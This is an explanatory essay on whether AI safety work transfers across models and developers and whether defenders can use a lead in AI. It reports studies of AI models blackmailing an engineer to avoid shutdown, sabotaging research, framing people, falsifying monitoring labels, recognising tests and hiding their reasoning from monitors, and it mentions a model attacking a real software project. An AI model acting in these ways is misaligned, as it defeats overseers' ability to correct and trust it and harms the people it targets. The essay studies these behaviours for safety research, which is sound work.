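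Amodei writes that if democracies slow down by more than their lead over authoritarian states, those states will pull ahead. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at GovAI, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian argues that the obstacle to slowing down is largely psychological. Chinese models have consistently tested months behind American ones, yet many Americans still describe China as catching up or even winning. If Qian is right, more precise measurements of the lag probably won't persuade people to slow down.

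A lag in months is also a poor guide to the difference in power between future systems. If AI improved twice as fast and the lag stayed at four months, the gap in ability would be as large as an eight-month lag produces today. Progress could speed up this much if AI systems took over most AI research. Leading companies might then also keep their best models to themselves, so rivals could no longer learn from those models' outputs. But a published discovery that made training much cheaper could let many more developers reach the same level at once.

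Developers' behaviour may change as their models become more dangerous. Z.ai delayed and restricted access to a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, and it might take stronger precautions with one that could help someone start a pandemic. But its customers and its government might want the weights released anyway. Tests of GLM-5.2 cannot show what Z.ai would do, because the company has not yet had to make that decision.

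Misuse tests provide the least evidence about whether a developer can control a system much more capable than people. The earlier calculation with five developers depended heavily on whether the careful developer's own system was already safe. American companies' better results on refusals are no evidence that their systems are safe, because a model can refuse every criminal's request and still attack a stranger's software project on its own initiative.

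## Whether safety work carries over to later models and other developers

Safety work on one model may carry over to the same developer's later models, other developers' models, both or neither. Developers usually train each new generation from scratch, so a new model doesn't inherit its predecessor's good behaviour. But the developer keeps its methods, its tests and most of its staff. Other developers get only what they can read about, buy, copy or learn from people they hire, and only if they choose to.

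### From one Claude model to the next

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to train this behavior out of its own models.

They blame the problem on a gap in the safety training of the Claude 4 models, which consisted almost entirely of conversations with a user. That was enough for chatbots, but it did not carry over to agents, which use software tools to act on their own. They think that when the model faced a situation its safety training had not covered, it fell back on what it had learned from human writing, treating the test as the start of a dramatic story and behaving as AIs in such stories do. Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more when the AI in the story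 had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

The researchers gave different kinds of extra training to copies of Sonnet 4, then tested whether the copies would blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Training on thousands of examples of an AI behaving well under similar temptations helped surprisingly little. It worked much better when the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons.

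The researchers then tried examples quite unlike the tests. In these examples, a user facing an ethical dilemma asks for advice, and the AI only has to give a thoughtful answer. The table shows how often the models misbehaved on average across the three tests. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Extra training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Resisting similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
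| The same, with ethical reasons | about 30 million tokens | 3% |
| The same, with ethical reasons and more examples | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advising users about their own dilemmas | 3 million tokens | 1% |

The advice had to be good for the training to work. Claude wrote it in several steps, finally revising each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles. When the researchers left out that last step, the trained model misbehaved in 19 percent of cases, almost as often as with no extra training.

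The researchers also ran a separate automated audit for many other kinds of misbehaviour. Training the model to resist temptations like those in the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in this audit, whereas the model trained on advice had the best overall result. Anthropic saw the same pattern in a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it had trained on temptations like those in the tests. The model almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the broader training.

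A model can probably learn to spot one kind of trap without learning why the behaviour is wrong. Kutasov and colleagues therefore regard training on cases like those in the test as risky, because it makes the test less able to reveal a problem that is still there.

The researchers also tested a method earlier in training. Before teaching a model to hold conversations, they trained it on documents about Anthropic's principles and stories about AIs that behave well. Its blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories were not written to be about blackmail. In a smaller model, the benefits lasted through later *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries things and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. But the rewards were for harmless behaviour, whereas much of the reinforcement learning that makes models more capable rewards them for completing tasks. Kutasov and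 colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat on tasks that reward cheating.

A low score could also mean that the model has learned to recognise a test of its ethics. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that think a lot about what a test is looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in tests, although OpenAI had expected them to behave better in tests. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the scores were still useful for comparing models. But OpenAI warns that a test that seems realistic to one generation of models may be obviously artificial to the next.

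### What this implies for a much stronger model

Anthropic's interpretability team was more pessimistic in December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues showed that well-chosen training can improve behaviour in situations very different from the training, while Lindsey described what often happens in practice. If Anthropic can reliably teach principles, it can hope that a much stronger model will behave well in situations nobody foresaw. If training usually affects only a narrow range of situations, each new use of AI will reveal new failures, and the company will have to fix them one by one. That works only while the failures are small enough to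 survive, which is Yudkowsky's objection to learning from weaker systems.

Results with stronger models are mixed so far. Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Anthropic's small and medium-sized models. By May 2026 Anthropic had used the methods on every model released since Opus 4.5 and had seen improvements, but it had no systematic evidence of how well they work as models grow. Two months later, Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during the British test.

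Some safety methods are already becoming less effective. Reading a model's written reasoning helps only if the model writes down the thoughts that matter. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey's team therefore wants to inspect models' internal activity directly. The team used to work mainly towards fully understanding how models function, but now concentrates on research likely to help within 18 months.

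People who do this work don't necessarily expect it to be enough. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger (2025) considered most current language models pretty well aligned but remained very worried about future ones. Hubinger later contributed to *Teaching Claude Why*, which also calls aligning superintelligence an unsolved problem.

### If the dangerous system is a different kind of AI

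All this evidence comes from language models, which learn first by predicting huge amounts of mostly human writing. Steve Byrnes, who disagreed with Nielsen about alignment, thinks superintelligence will be a different kind of AI that works more like a human brain. If he is right, much of the safety work on today's models may not apply to it, even if the same companies build it.

*Foom & Doom 2* (Byrnes, 2025) argues that today's models seem fairly nice because they imitate people. When a language model learns that people use certain words in a certain situation, it starts to use those words in that situation too. It picks up human habits along with human skills, and later training mostly strengthens some of these habits and weakens others.

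Byrnes illustrates this with invented numbers for a difficult mathematical proof. An untrained model has a 1 in 10<sup>50</sup> chance of writing a correct proof. The chance rises to 0.1 percent after the model learns from text, to 1 percent after training on feedback, and to 30 percent after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. With these numbers, learning from text accounts for 47 of the roughly 49.5 tenfold increases in the chance of a correct proof.

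All of a brain-like AI's skilled behaviour would come from reinforcement learning, not from imitating people in this way. If it watched a man queue for ice cream, it would learn that people who queue get ice cream, but it wouldn't acquire any wish to queue or to be polite. Similarly, it could understand what makes people suffer without caring whether they do.

Developers of a brain-like AI could reward it for kind behaviour, but only for behaviour they notice. An AI that avoids doing harm would earn the same rewards as one that avoids getting caught, and Byrnes expects training to produce the second kind. He doesn't think human feedback would solve this, because it only gently adjusts a language model's existing behaviour, whereas rewards would have to create all of a brain-like AI's behaviour. Such an AI would also keep learning as it worked, so passing a safety test would not show that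 it was still safe a month later.

*Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) adds that one consumer graphics chip might be enough to train such a system to human level, so tens of thousands of groups could train a superintelligence once the method was known. Byrnes also expects little warning, because it might take at most 30 person-years of further research to get from the new kind of AI's first impressive result to superintelligence. His evidence is the human brain, whose design is simple enough to fit in the genome and yet lets people invent science and run companies.

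If Byrnes is right on both points, safety work on current models would do little to reduce the risks from the most dangerous systems, and a great many less careful developers could build those systems. That would make the case against safety work on current systems very strong.

Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, disputes both points in replies to the posts. He agrees that the two kinds of AI could differ in ways that matter for alignment, but he expects human feedback, interpretability and methods of controlling untrusted AI to transfer straightforwardly. He also expects weaker versions of any new kind of AI to come first, perhaps combined with language models. He thinks somebody with a far larger computing cluster would train a system that could do much of AI research, and that this would happen more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a graphics chip.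 In that case, the leading companies would probably build the new kind of AI first and have some time to adapt their safety methods.

They also disagree about how quickly such an AI would pass human ability. Byrnes points to AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games. Getting it to the level of a skilled human was hard, but making it far better than any human took little additional research. Greenblatt replies that, for Go, this second stage probably took 30 to 300 times as much computing power. Another commenter argues that the brain evolved in small steps, each of which must have been useful, so researchers who copied only part of its design should also get something useful. One reply is that a modern steam engine also developed from simpler engines that worked, but a copy built piece by piece may not run until the last piece is in place.

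Nobody has built a brain-like AI to test these claims, but Byrnes also made predictions about language models, and one of those has held up poorly. He expected them to remain research aids, comparable to programming software or Google, and not to become independent researchers. For example, he said the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, might stay unsolved even after companies had spent billions of dollars on it. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved it in November 2026. This makes it much harder to rule out that language models will become superintelligent, though it doesn't show that they will.

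Byrnes allowed that language models might become that capable, but only through far more reinforcement learning, which he argued would weaken the habits they had copied from people. He added that they might also invent the brain-like kind of AI themselves. The claim about reinforcement learning is easier to test, because developers already use more of it than they once did. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that training for ability was not the main cause of blackmail in the Claude 4 models. But the experiment in which good behaviour lasted used rewards for harmlessness, so it is weak evidence against Byrnes. A better test would reward only success at difficult tasks, increase this training, and measure whether good behaviour lasts.

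Byrnes still works on alignment, studying how the brain produces compassion in the hope of writing a reward function (the code that determines what an AI finds rewarding) that would produce it in an AI. He wants this work done before anyone has a brain-like AI to experiment on. It doesn't depend on current models, so a funder who finds him even partly convincing could support it alongside research on language models.

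### How safety reaches other developers

Publication is the most direct way for safety work to reach other developers. Kutasov and colleagues describe how they produced their training examples, which total 3 million tokens. That is a small amount of text, so the cost of the data need not deter other developers. They hope other leading companies will use the techniques, but warn that the results may depend on details of Anthropic's training that they haven't documented. Another developer would also have to choose the principles, and a method that teaches a model the reasons behind Anthropic's principles might also teach it the reasons behind an army's.

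Shared tests are easier for other developers to adopt, because a company can run them without changing how it builds its models. Anthropic has released an auditing tool called Petri, and in July 2026 it published case studies in which leading models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud and falsified the labels used to monitor AI. A developer may still choose not to fix the problems such tests reveal.

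AI may make safety work easier. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude worked by itself on ten kinds of alignment failure, searching the research literature, proposing training methods and testing them. For all ten, it found a fix that improved the models' scores on public tests without making them less capable. A developer with few safety researchers could one day use an AI agent in the same way. But a model can do very well on one test and still misbehave elsewhere, as Sonnet 4.5 did, so a developer who cared mainly about public test scores might stop too early.

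Staff who change jobs take their safety knowledge with them, along with everything else they know. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, where some had worked on training with human feedback, and they also knew how to build large models. Their move spread safety methods and created another frontier developer. A safety specialist who joins a careless company may do more good there than at a careful one, but only if the company lets them influence its decisions.

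Customers mostly demand safeguards that protect them. A company that lets an AI agent read its email has good reason to worry that hidden instructions could hijack the agent, but much less reason to pay for a model that refuses to help strangers attack other companies. GLM-5.2 fits this pattern, since it resisted known hijacking attacks but complied with requests to help develop attacks on software. Customer demand may therefore lead less careful developers to make their models more reliable, but not much harder to misuse.

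### Copying the skill without the safeguard

Distillation, in which one model (the student) learns from the outputs of another (the teacher), can quickly spread abilities from a leading company to its rivals. Good behaviour might spread too, since the student learns from a well-behaved teacher.

But a rival can copy a model's skills without its safeguards. Suppose it asks a careful company's model a million programming questions and trains its own model on the answers. The answers contain a lot of programming skill but hardly any refusals, because the questions were harmless, and the rival can delete the few refusals that do appear. The answers also don't include the filters and account checks that run on the careful company's servers. Anthropic argued in early 2026 that models trained this way without permission are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. It has a commercial interest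 in stopping such copying, but the reasoning is sound.

A teacher model can also pass unintended traits to a student model trained on its output. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a model a fondness for owls and had it write lists of numbers. When they trained another copy of the original model on those lists, it became fond of owls too. Harmful tendencies spread in the same way. The effect largely disappeared when the teacher and student started from different underlying models. So a developer might accidentally pass good or bad traits between models built on the same base, but a rival with its own base model probably wouldn't pick up a teacher's good character this way.

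A developer could also distil safety on purpose. Claude wrote the advice that Kutasov and colleagues used for training, and a less careful developer could train its own model on similar advice. Restrictions that stop rivals from copying a model's abilities may also stop them from copying its good behaviour. A careful company could avoid this by publishing the advice as a free dataset while keeping its other restrictions.

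### Safeguards for models that others will alter

Because users can cheaply remove trained refusals from an open-weight model, some researchers try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start.

The best-known experiment is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). The researchers filtered out training texts about potentially dangerous biology, then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. These models knew much less about the dangerous topics than models trained on unfiltered data, and did as well on unrelated tasks.

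The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on text about biological threats. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of this training on 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after the initial training. Filtering therefore protects much better than refusals do, although an attacker with more data and computing power could presumably keep training until the knowledge returned. Evo 2, the genetic model whose developers left human viruses out of its training data, has the same weakness.

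Filtering also failed without any retraining, because the models could use the missing information when the researchers put it in the request. An AI agent that can search the web might therefore find much of what its developers removed. Filtering is most useful for knowledge that is hard to find and that the model cannot work out for itself, and a stronger model can probably work out more. A developer could filter out papers on particular pathogens, but hacking draws on the same knowledge as ordinary programming, so removing that knowledge would ruin the model for many honest users.

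Anthropic has also studied modular pretraining, which confines knowledge with both harmful and beneficial uses to separate parts of a model that the developer can switch on or off. A company could give approved biologists a version with the biology module and give everyone else a version without it. If it ever released the weights, it could leave the module out. This might avoid some of the cost of filtering, since the company wouldn't need to train a second model for the biologists. But an attacker could still try to train the released model on the missing knowledge or supply that knowledge in a prompt.

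These methods limit what people can do with a careful developer's model after its release. They don't stop another developer from training on the unfiltered data, and they don't make a model with bad aims any better behaved.

### Which kinds of work carry over best

Ways to find failures, such as shared tests and published accounts of what went wrong, carry over best. Other developers can use them even if they build their models differently, although the tests need regular replacement as models learn to recognise them. Teaching a model the reasons for a behaviour carries over to new situations better than training it on particular cases, but developers have to repeat the training for each new model. Filtering the training data protects copies of a model better than training the model to refuse requests. Monitoring and account checks carry over worst to copies run by other people.

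The evidence that safety work carries over is strongest for a developer's own next few models. It includes controlled comparisons, but the most detailed ones come from Anthropic, which was judging its own methods. For other developers, showing that a method has spread is easier than showing that it made their models safer. There is no direct evidence that safety work carries over to a superintelligence or to the brain-like AI that Byrnes expects.

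Even weak carry-over could matter a great deal, though. In the earlier example of five developers, the careful one could do as much good by lowering each of the others' risks from 10 to about 9.8 percent as by making its own system perfectly safe. But if the same research also helped those developers build more dangerous systems, and this raised each of their risks by 0.2 percentage points, the benefit would disappear.

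## Whether a lead can be turned into protection for everyone

A careful developer that can't make other developers' models safer may still be able to protect people from those models. Karnofsky's idea of containment partly depends on this. The leading companies encounter each new danger first, so they could warn everyone else and help fix weaknesses before the next developer's model exploits them. This idea had a large test in cybersecurity in 2026.

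### Why the leaders meet each danger first

Training a model to a given standard keeps getting cheaper, because chips provide more computing power per dollar and better algorithms need less of it. Training a model to label the pictures in a well-known test set with 93 percent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) analyze how this trend affects developers with different budgets.

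They write a model's performance as p = f(i), where i is the money its developer spends on computing power for training. Better chips and algorithms raise f, so any given sum buys more performance. More developers can then afford a given level of performance (the *access effect*), and the biggest spenders can train more capable models than before (the *performance effect*).

Suppose the cost of training a model with any given ability falls to a tenth every two years. GPT-3 roughly followed this path. Training it cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. Suppose also that a large company spends $1 billion on each new model, a mid-sized company $100 million, and a research group $1 million, and that in 2026 it costs $1 billion to train a model that can find serious flaws in most software.

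| Year | Cost of training a model with this ability | Who can now afford it | What the large company's newest model would have cost in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $1 billion | The large company | $1 billion |
| 2028 | $100 million | The mid-sized company too | $10 billion |
| 2032 | $1 million | The research group too | $1 trillion |

The large company has two years to prepare for the mid-sized company's model and six to prepare for the research group's. By then it also has much stronger models to help it prepare. Pilz and colleagues use the term "critical period" for the time between the discovery of a dangerous ability and its spread to malicious or irresponsible people.

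The real period can be much shorter. Z.ai came close to Mythos Preview's hacking ability in five months, and once it published GLM-5.3's weights, nobody else had to pay for the training. Theft of the weights would have the same effect. A leader can also miss a danger in its own model if it doesn't test for it. Its advantage shrinks in any field where improving models no longer makes them more useful, though it may still be able to run many more copies than an attacker.

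### Preparing society as well as restricting models

As development costs fall, a government that wants to stop a dangerous ability from spreading has to monitor ever smaller developers. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) consider this impractical and undesirable beyond a certain point. They want governments and companies to put more effort into *adaptation*, which means reducing the harm an ability does once it has spread.

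They describe a chain of five steps: somebody develops an ability, it spreads, somebody uses it dangerously, that use causes an initial harm, and wider damage follows. Refusals, filters and limits on release act on the first two steps, while adaptation acts on the other three. In one of their examples, a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails to an arms manufacturer's staff, steals the company's secrets and sells them to a foreign state. The company can make this harder by keeping employees' contact details private, training staff to spot fake emails and letting only a few people open the most sensitive files. It can also store false documents among the real ones, so that a successful theft does less damage.

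These measures work the same way no matter who built the criminal's model or how carelessly. They also leave models' useful abilities in place, whereas removing a model's knowledge of virology makes it less useful to medical students as well as terrorists.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner explains why restrictions alone won't last. Only a few developers can build the world's strongest model at any given time, so governments can keep track of them. But someone who wants to attack a power grid needs only a model that is good enough, and more people can get one every year. Toner imagines a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to investigate anyone who owned a large enough plot of land, because soil naturally contains traces of uranium.

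Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the months or years before an ability spreads. Developers can lengthen it by delaying the release of open-weight models, and forecasters by predicting abilities earlier. Governments could use the time to stockpile protective equipment, plan for recovery after an attack and help power and water companies improve their security. Some of this work would use the best AI models, but much of it needs no AI.

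Toner acknowledges that the buffer may be too short for society to adapt if several new dangers arrive within a few years, along with economic upheaval and international crises. Toner is also much less hopeful that adaptation would work against AI systems that are more capable than people and act against them.

### Why good systems might fail to stop bad ones

Byrnes (2022) argues in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* that powerful, well-behaved AGIs would often fail to stop dangerous ones built by less careful developers. Attack may be easier than defence, the good systems may lack resources, and people may not trust them with enough power. In some cases, the only defence may be to prevent the dangerous system from being created.

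Byrnes doubts that better cybersecurity, international cooperation or a more resilient society would solve these problems. The options he thinks might work are extreme:

- stopping everyone, by force, from building an AGI
- defending the world with friendly AGIs that people could not correct or switch off
- building an enormous defence system after an AGI has already caused a catastrophe

He considers all of these unlikely. Responsible people would hesitate to use an AGI so aggressively, and a mistake could itself be disastrous.

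The law makes the problem of trust worse. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* considers what an obedient defensive AI could legally do. A security company could use it to protect clients' computers but might have few legal ways to act on anyone else's. A police force could act only after somebody broke the law, and only in its own country. An army that acted abroad might start a war. Meanwhile, a hostile AI could break into servers, steal money and hire people to do its work.

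Defenders have some advantages of their own, including lawful access to money and staff, public support and help from the authorities. They can also combine several imperfect defences so that each catches some of what the others miss. Three independent defences that each stop 90 percent of attacks would let only one attack in 1,000 through. But AI makes it easy to attack repeatedly, and an attacker who tried 1,000 times would have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Adding defences also doesn't help against an attack that bypasses all of them.

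Pilz and colleagues would reply to Byrnes that the leaders' stronger models can often make up for the attacker's advantage. But they accept that this may fail where attack is much easier than defence, or where a careless company or hostile state is close behind. It also fails if nobody can control the strongest models. Governments might have to pay companies to build defences and let AI act on sensitive networks without waiting for human approval, which would create new risks.

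Some of this disagreement arises because the writers have different dangers in mind. Bernardi and colleagues, like Toner, write mainly about people who misuse AI, while Byrnes writes about AI that nobody controls. Evidence about today's hackers can show whether defenders keep up when they have better tools, and how much they trust those tools, but it can't settle whether good systems could stop an uncontrolled AI.

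### Project Glasswing

When Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview in April 2026, it was trying to turn its lead into protection. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the first partners, which could use the model to look for flaws in their own software. Over 40 other organisations got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

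Anthropic's May progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026), explains the restriction. No company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of such a model, and other developers would soon have similar models. After a month, most partners had each found hundreds of serious flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6.

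The programmer Simon Willison supported the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). The security expert Bruce Schneier called the project "a fantastic PR move" in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) and denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws. Mozilla's results suggest that Mythos Preview was better, although Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time. AISI's tests also suggest this, because Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks. If Schneier is right, the restriction gave defenders less extra time than Anthropic supposes, because attackers could already find the same flaws with other models.

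Schneier also complained that almost none of the flaws had been fixed and that Anthropic wouldn't release the details. Anthropic (2026) now publishes a running count of the flaws that Claude models have found in open-source software (software whose code anyone can read and reuse). The figures below are from 2 November.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude models found | 37,966 |
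| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to the people who maintain the software | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by those maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed in a new release | 629 |

The security company VulnCheck judged the same project more harshly. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) adds that Anthropic had reported 4,866 more to maintainers. Between early September and early November, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings to its total, but the number marked as fixed rose by only 15.

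KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) compares the two counts. The higher count, 629, includes every reported flaw for which the maintainers have released a fix, even if they never replied to Anthropic. The lower count, 217, includes only entries with the status "fixed". VulnCheck sells data about software flaws and Anthropic sells the model, so each has a commercial interest in how the results look. Maintainers had fixed only about 4 percent of the flaws reported to them by the lower count, and about 12 percent by the higher.

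However, these figures leave out most of Project Glasswing. According to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, the partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, while Anthropic's scanning of open-source software had found 5,500 by October. A company can fix its own product without telling anyone, so the public counts don't include those repairs. The figure of 217 still points to a serious problem with open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain.

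### Why finding flaws outran fixing them

Claude can search many projects for flaws at once, but people do most of the work that follows. They have to reproduce each flaw, judge how serious it is, check whether a fix already exists and write a report. A maintainer then has to design a fix. Anthropic found in May that fixing a serious flaw took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked it to send reports more slowly.

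By November Anthropic had sent its 5,087 reports to 680 projects, or about 7.5 per project. At two weeks per fix, a project with the average number of reports would need about 15 weeks to fix them one at a time. Even if every report had arrived on the first day, that would have taken most of the five months before GLM-5.3 appeared. But Anthropic was still finding and reporting flaws at the end of October.

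Many reports also turn out to be wrong or unimportant. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, published 34 reports from Anthropic. They rejected 19, confirmed six as minor flaws and had yet to assess nine, according to VulnCheck. KIberblick mentions an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5 percent of flaws as critical or high in severity, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent. Anthropic now lets maintainers request scans and check the results themselves, and it has sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to projects that asked for them. Projects get the information sooner, but volunteers have to do more of the checking.

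Byrnes's point about trust applies here in a mild form. Maintainers could save a lot of time by letting an AI repair their code unsupervised, but Mythos 5's attack on a real software project gives them good reason not to. If researchers could make such models trustworthy, defenders could use them with far less checking. Alignment work on a careful company's own models could therefore also help protect people from other developers' models.

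Companies fix flaws in their own code faster than open-source maintainers do. Anthropic's business customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to fix over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, without having to persuade an overworked volunteer that each one was real. Some of the apparent open-source delay also comes from undercounting, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. Anthropic usually gives them 90 days before it publishes the details, so they have had little time to fix recently reported flaws.

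Releasing a fix protects only the people who install it, and it helps attackers work out where the flaw was, as GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox showed. But installing updates in a hurry is risky too. TechRadar's *We are too busy currently* reports that rushed security updates probably caused a series of failures in November that affected Microsoft services, banks and American air traffic control.

### How attackers used AI

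More than 100,000 security flaws were publicly recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice as many as in all of 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 percent, which suggests that most of the new discoveries are of little use to them. But because the total has doubled, the number of exploited flaws has doubled too, from roughly 700 to 1,400.

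Attackers had exploited only two of the 442 flaws that VulnCheck could trace to Anthropic. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But a successful defence would also produce a low number, since the project aimed to find flaws before attackers did.

In November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* (2026) describes how attackers combined automated tools designed to test a company's defences with cheap open models or illegally resold access to AI models. Some attacks broke into systems or disabled services. The attackers used no new flaws or unusual tools, but AI made their attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

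Many of the weaknesses were not programming errors. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* describes tools that look for systems exposed to the internet and quickly try lists of weak passwords. Repairing every flaw Project Glasswing found would not have stopped these attacks. The NCSC says basic security practices still work, which supports Bernardi and colleagues' case for preparing society. But organisations have to adopt them, and many have put this off for years.

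The NCSC had warned that by 2027 AI would almost certainly lead to more attacks on systems without the latest security fixes. It was right about the increase but didn't foresee how much attackers could achieve by exploiting weak passwords. Early forecasts lengthen Toner's adaptation buffer only if people act on them.

The attacks increased in the month Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, but that doesn't prove GLM-5.3 caused the increase. Attacks this simple may not have needed so strong a model, and free automated attack tools had appeared earlier in the year. The NCSC's account supports the claim that less careful developers matter, because cheap open models gave attackers what they needed. But some attackers instead used resold access to models that companies run themselves. Those companies can detect and close suspicious accounts, so misuse safeguards on current models can still stop some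 of these attacks.

So far, better AI has helped defenders much more with finding flaws quickly than with repairing them. This partly supports Byrnes, since an attacker needs only one way in that defenders haven't fixed or blocked. But the attacks have not yet caused a global catastrophe, and much of the remaining work, such as changing passwords, is tedious but possible. A much stronger AI, though, might find ways in that no ordinary precaution would block.

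### Why biology may be harder to defend

Once programmers have fixed a software flaw, they can send the repair to millions of computers at almost no cost. To protect people from a disease, however, researchers have to develop and test a vaccine or drug, factories have to make it, and health workers have to deliver it. A company can also restore a damaged computer from a backup, whereas any deaths that occur before a treatment arrives are permanent.

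A lead in AI may therefore give less protection against biological attacks. Bengio feared that defenders would struggle to find a cure, and Pilz and colleagues think this could happen even if they had the stronger AI. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* rates biology as strongly favouring attackers, though it calls its ratings speculative.

Software companies can also learn from thousands of small attacks and improve their defences after each one. *You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1* argues that this trial and error doesn't suit technologies that could cause a catastrophe, because the first serious failure may be too destructive to learn from. It also argues that there is no single balance between attack and defence. If that's right, we could infer little about biology from success or failure in cybersecurity.

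A biological attacker needs laboratory equipment and physical materials as well as information, which gives defenders an opportunity they lack in software. Companies can screen orders for synthetic DNA, and governments can control some of the equipment. Other measures would help against many diseases, including those nobody has identified yet. Toner suggests broad-spectrum antiviral drugs, stocks of protective equipment, better disease monitoring and factories that can quickly increase vaccine production. People can start on all of these before they know which model will become dangerous or who will release it.

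But these preparations could take years, whereas the lead in hacking lasted only months. Pilz and colleagues therefore want governments to prepare early to restrict the spread of abilities that strongly favour attackers. In biology, filtering an open-weight model's training data or delaying its release could be well worthwhile even if it only postponed the danger, provided somebody used the extra time to build the defences.

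## Whether the two kinds of work compete for money, people and attention

Building defences and making current models safe both take money, skilled people and political support, but one crowds out the other only if they draw on the same supply. For example, a company that stopped improving its chatbot's filters would probably not spend the savings on vaccine factories.

### Public attention

The most direct tests of whether one concern about AI displaces another come from public opinion research. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the complaint that talk of human extinction makes people care less about harms such as bias and misinformation. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States.

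Participants read five headlines with short opening texts about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the texts differed in content but not in style. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated AI's ability to cause various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, and how much they would matter.

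The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this difference was just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. The third and largest experiment did not reproduce the difference.

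*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* treats this as proof that the complaint is false. Hoes was more careful in a University of Zurich announcement, and said only that discussing long-term risks does not automatically come at the expense of present ones. The experiments also tested whether talk of later dangers distracts from present ones, not whether present safety work distracts from later dangers. They measured opinions rather than budgets or careers, so participants could rate every danger highly without having to choose between them the way a minister with time for only one AI bill would have to.

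Concern about present harms might even help efforts to address later risks. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public pressure, and that concern rises when messages are about jobs, relationships or mental health. Such pressure could make politicians more willing to regulate AI in general. But a law about chatbots' effects on teenagers may do nothing about an open-weight model that helps hackers.

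### Where the money and people go

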